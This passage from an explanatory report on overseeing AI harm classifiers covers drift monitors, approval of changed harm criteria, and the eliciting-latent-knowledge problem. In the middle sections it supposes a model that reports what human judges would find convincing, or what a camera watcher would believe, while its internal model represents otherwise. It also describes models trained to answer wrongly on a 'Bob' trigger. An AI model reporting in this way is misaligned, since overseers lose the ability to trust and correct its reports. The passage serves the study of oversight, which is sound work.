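| Overall wording | 0.078 | 0.30 | no |
| Share of comments attacking someone's identity | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | yes |
| Share of comments that were toxic but missed | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | yes |

The share of comments that the classifier called toxic fell by only 0.1 points, so someone watching only that share would have thought nothing had changed. On a second dataset, of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, the overall measure reached 0.28 and again triggered no alarm, although the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 13 points.

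The result depends partly on the thresholds, which Xin and colleagues chose themselves. A threshold of 0.25 for overall wording would have raised an alarm on the second dataset. About half the comments in the news-site test were toxic, far more than in most real discussions, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. The monitor for missed comments also needs correct labels, which a live service often gets late or not at all. Despite these limits, an overseer of harm judgments should track missed cases, withdrawn verdicts and different groups of people separately.

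DriftGuard also retrains the classifier when any monitor raises an alarm. Retraining a harm judge this way would be risky, because the new training labels may reflect a wider or narrower criterion for harm that nobody has approved.

### When the AI's claims are finer than human understanding

These tests are weaker when nobody can check the new model's claims about people. Suppose it reports that the clerk feels a kind of shame that he cannot describe and no psychologist has named. Human judges can decide whether such shame would count as harm, but they cannot tell whether he feels it.

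In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described the general problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out internally, even where people cannot verify the answer. The group called this *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond. The AI's internal model may represent the theft. If someone asks whether the diamond is there, an AI that reports what its model represents will answer no, but one that has learned to predict what a person watching the camera would believe will answer yes.

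Ordinary training does not easily separate these two ways of answering. People can reward correct answers only where they can tell what is correct, and in those cases both ways usually produce the same answer. The answers differ when people would be fooled, which is when an honest report matters most.

A model that has learned to explain people's feelings may have the same fault. If it was rewarded in training for explanations that human judges found convincing, it might attribute the clerk's mood to loneliness because judges would accept that, even though its internal model represents a different cause. It might also omit a real harm that judges would find implausible. Showing the findings to human judges would not reveal either error, because the findings would already fit what people tend to believe.

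The problem still appears to have no general solution. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no human answers. It searches inside a model for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Other researchers then pointed out that many features behave this way, including what some character in the text believes. In later experiments, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and found that probes could often still recover the right answer from the models' activations. That is encouraging, but the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which nobody has for feelings that people cannot yet recognize.

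An overseer can narrow down what an AI believes about harm by watching what it does, but cannot determine it fully. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an AI in several environments can also narrow the range of decisions it might make in a new one. An overseer therefore learns more from varied cases than from many similar ones.

Some fine-grained claims about minds also lead to checkable predictions. If the new model attributes to the clerk a kind of shame that has no name, it might predict that he will refuse the next invitation to lunch but accept one from a colleague who has also been left out. If such predictions are right more often than those of the old model and of people who know him, that is evidence that the new model's account of him is more accurate, but not that his shame counts as harm. The clerk's own view also matters, though he may lack the words to confirm the claim,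 or may agree because the AI suggested it.

### What to do when the tests disagree

The tests will sometimes give conflicting results. Human judges may accept the new findings and call the people harmed, while a follow-up shows that those people are doing as well as anyone else. Or a comparison of the model's internals may show a new link between exclusion and harm, while the people who wrote the instructions say they always wanted such cases reported. In that case, the model's criterion has changed to one closer to what they intended.

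Zhang and Yang propose a rule for replacing an AI judge, based on about 200 scores on anchor cases. The overseer rejects the new judge if it gives nearly every case the same score. If it ranks the cases differently from the old judge by more than chance would explain, the overseer scores everything again or keeps the old judge. If only the general level of its scores has shifted, the overseer *calibrates* it by converting its scores to the old scale. The thresholds are tentative, and Zhang and Yang had already seen most of their data when they set them.

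If a new model gives higher harm scores because it recognizes suffering that the old one missed, calibrating its scores to the old model's scale can remove the flags on those cases. An overseer should calibrate only after checking that the additional flags don't reflect better detection.

In doubtful cases, it is safer to treat the wider use of "harm" as a proposed change that needs human approval. Cases that clearly meet the old criterion need no approval, since the system's mandate already covers them. For the rest, whoever has authority over the criterion should see a sample of the conversations, the evidence about each person, both verdicts and an estimate of how many people the change would affect. Until they decide, the company should publish a separate figure for the doubtful cases. If they approve the change, it should rescore old conversations under the new criterion so that the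 change does not look like a rise in harm.

The company should also keep its original anchor set after every approved change. Suppose it compares each version only with the one before and investigates only when an update alters more than 10% of the anchor verdicts. Five updates that each turn a different 8% of the cases from "not harmed" to "harmed" would escape investigation, even though together they would change 40% of the verdicts.

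Approval takes time, and some of the people waiting are really being harmed. In the invented example, 280 of the 700 extra flags come from better detection, according to the average estimate. If each flag concerns a different person, a three-month review of all 700 would leave those 280 people without help for three months each, or 70 years combined. Releasing the clear cases immediately would reduce that total, but some of the 280 will be hard to tell from the other flagged cases, especially when the harm is subtle.

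The company can therefore separate the decision to help someone from the decision to count that person as harmed. If a flag has probability *p* of being right under the approved criterion, acting on it before approval is worthwhile when:

p × benefit of helping a harmed person > (1 − p) × cost of acting on a wrong flag

When *p* is 40% (280 in 700), the benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be more than one and a half times the harm of acting on a wrong one. A message that offers support and is easy to ignore will usually pass this test, and where someone's life may be at risk, even a low probability can justify a prompt call from a trained person. Telling the clerk's manager that his colleagues are bullying him should normally wait for approval, because it could damage several people's working lives if the flag is wrong.
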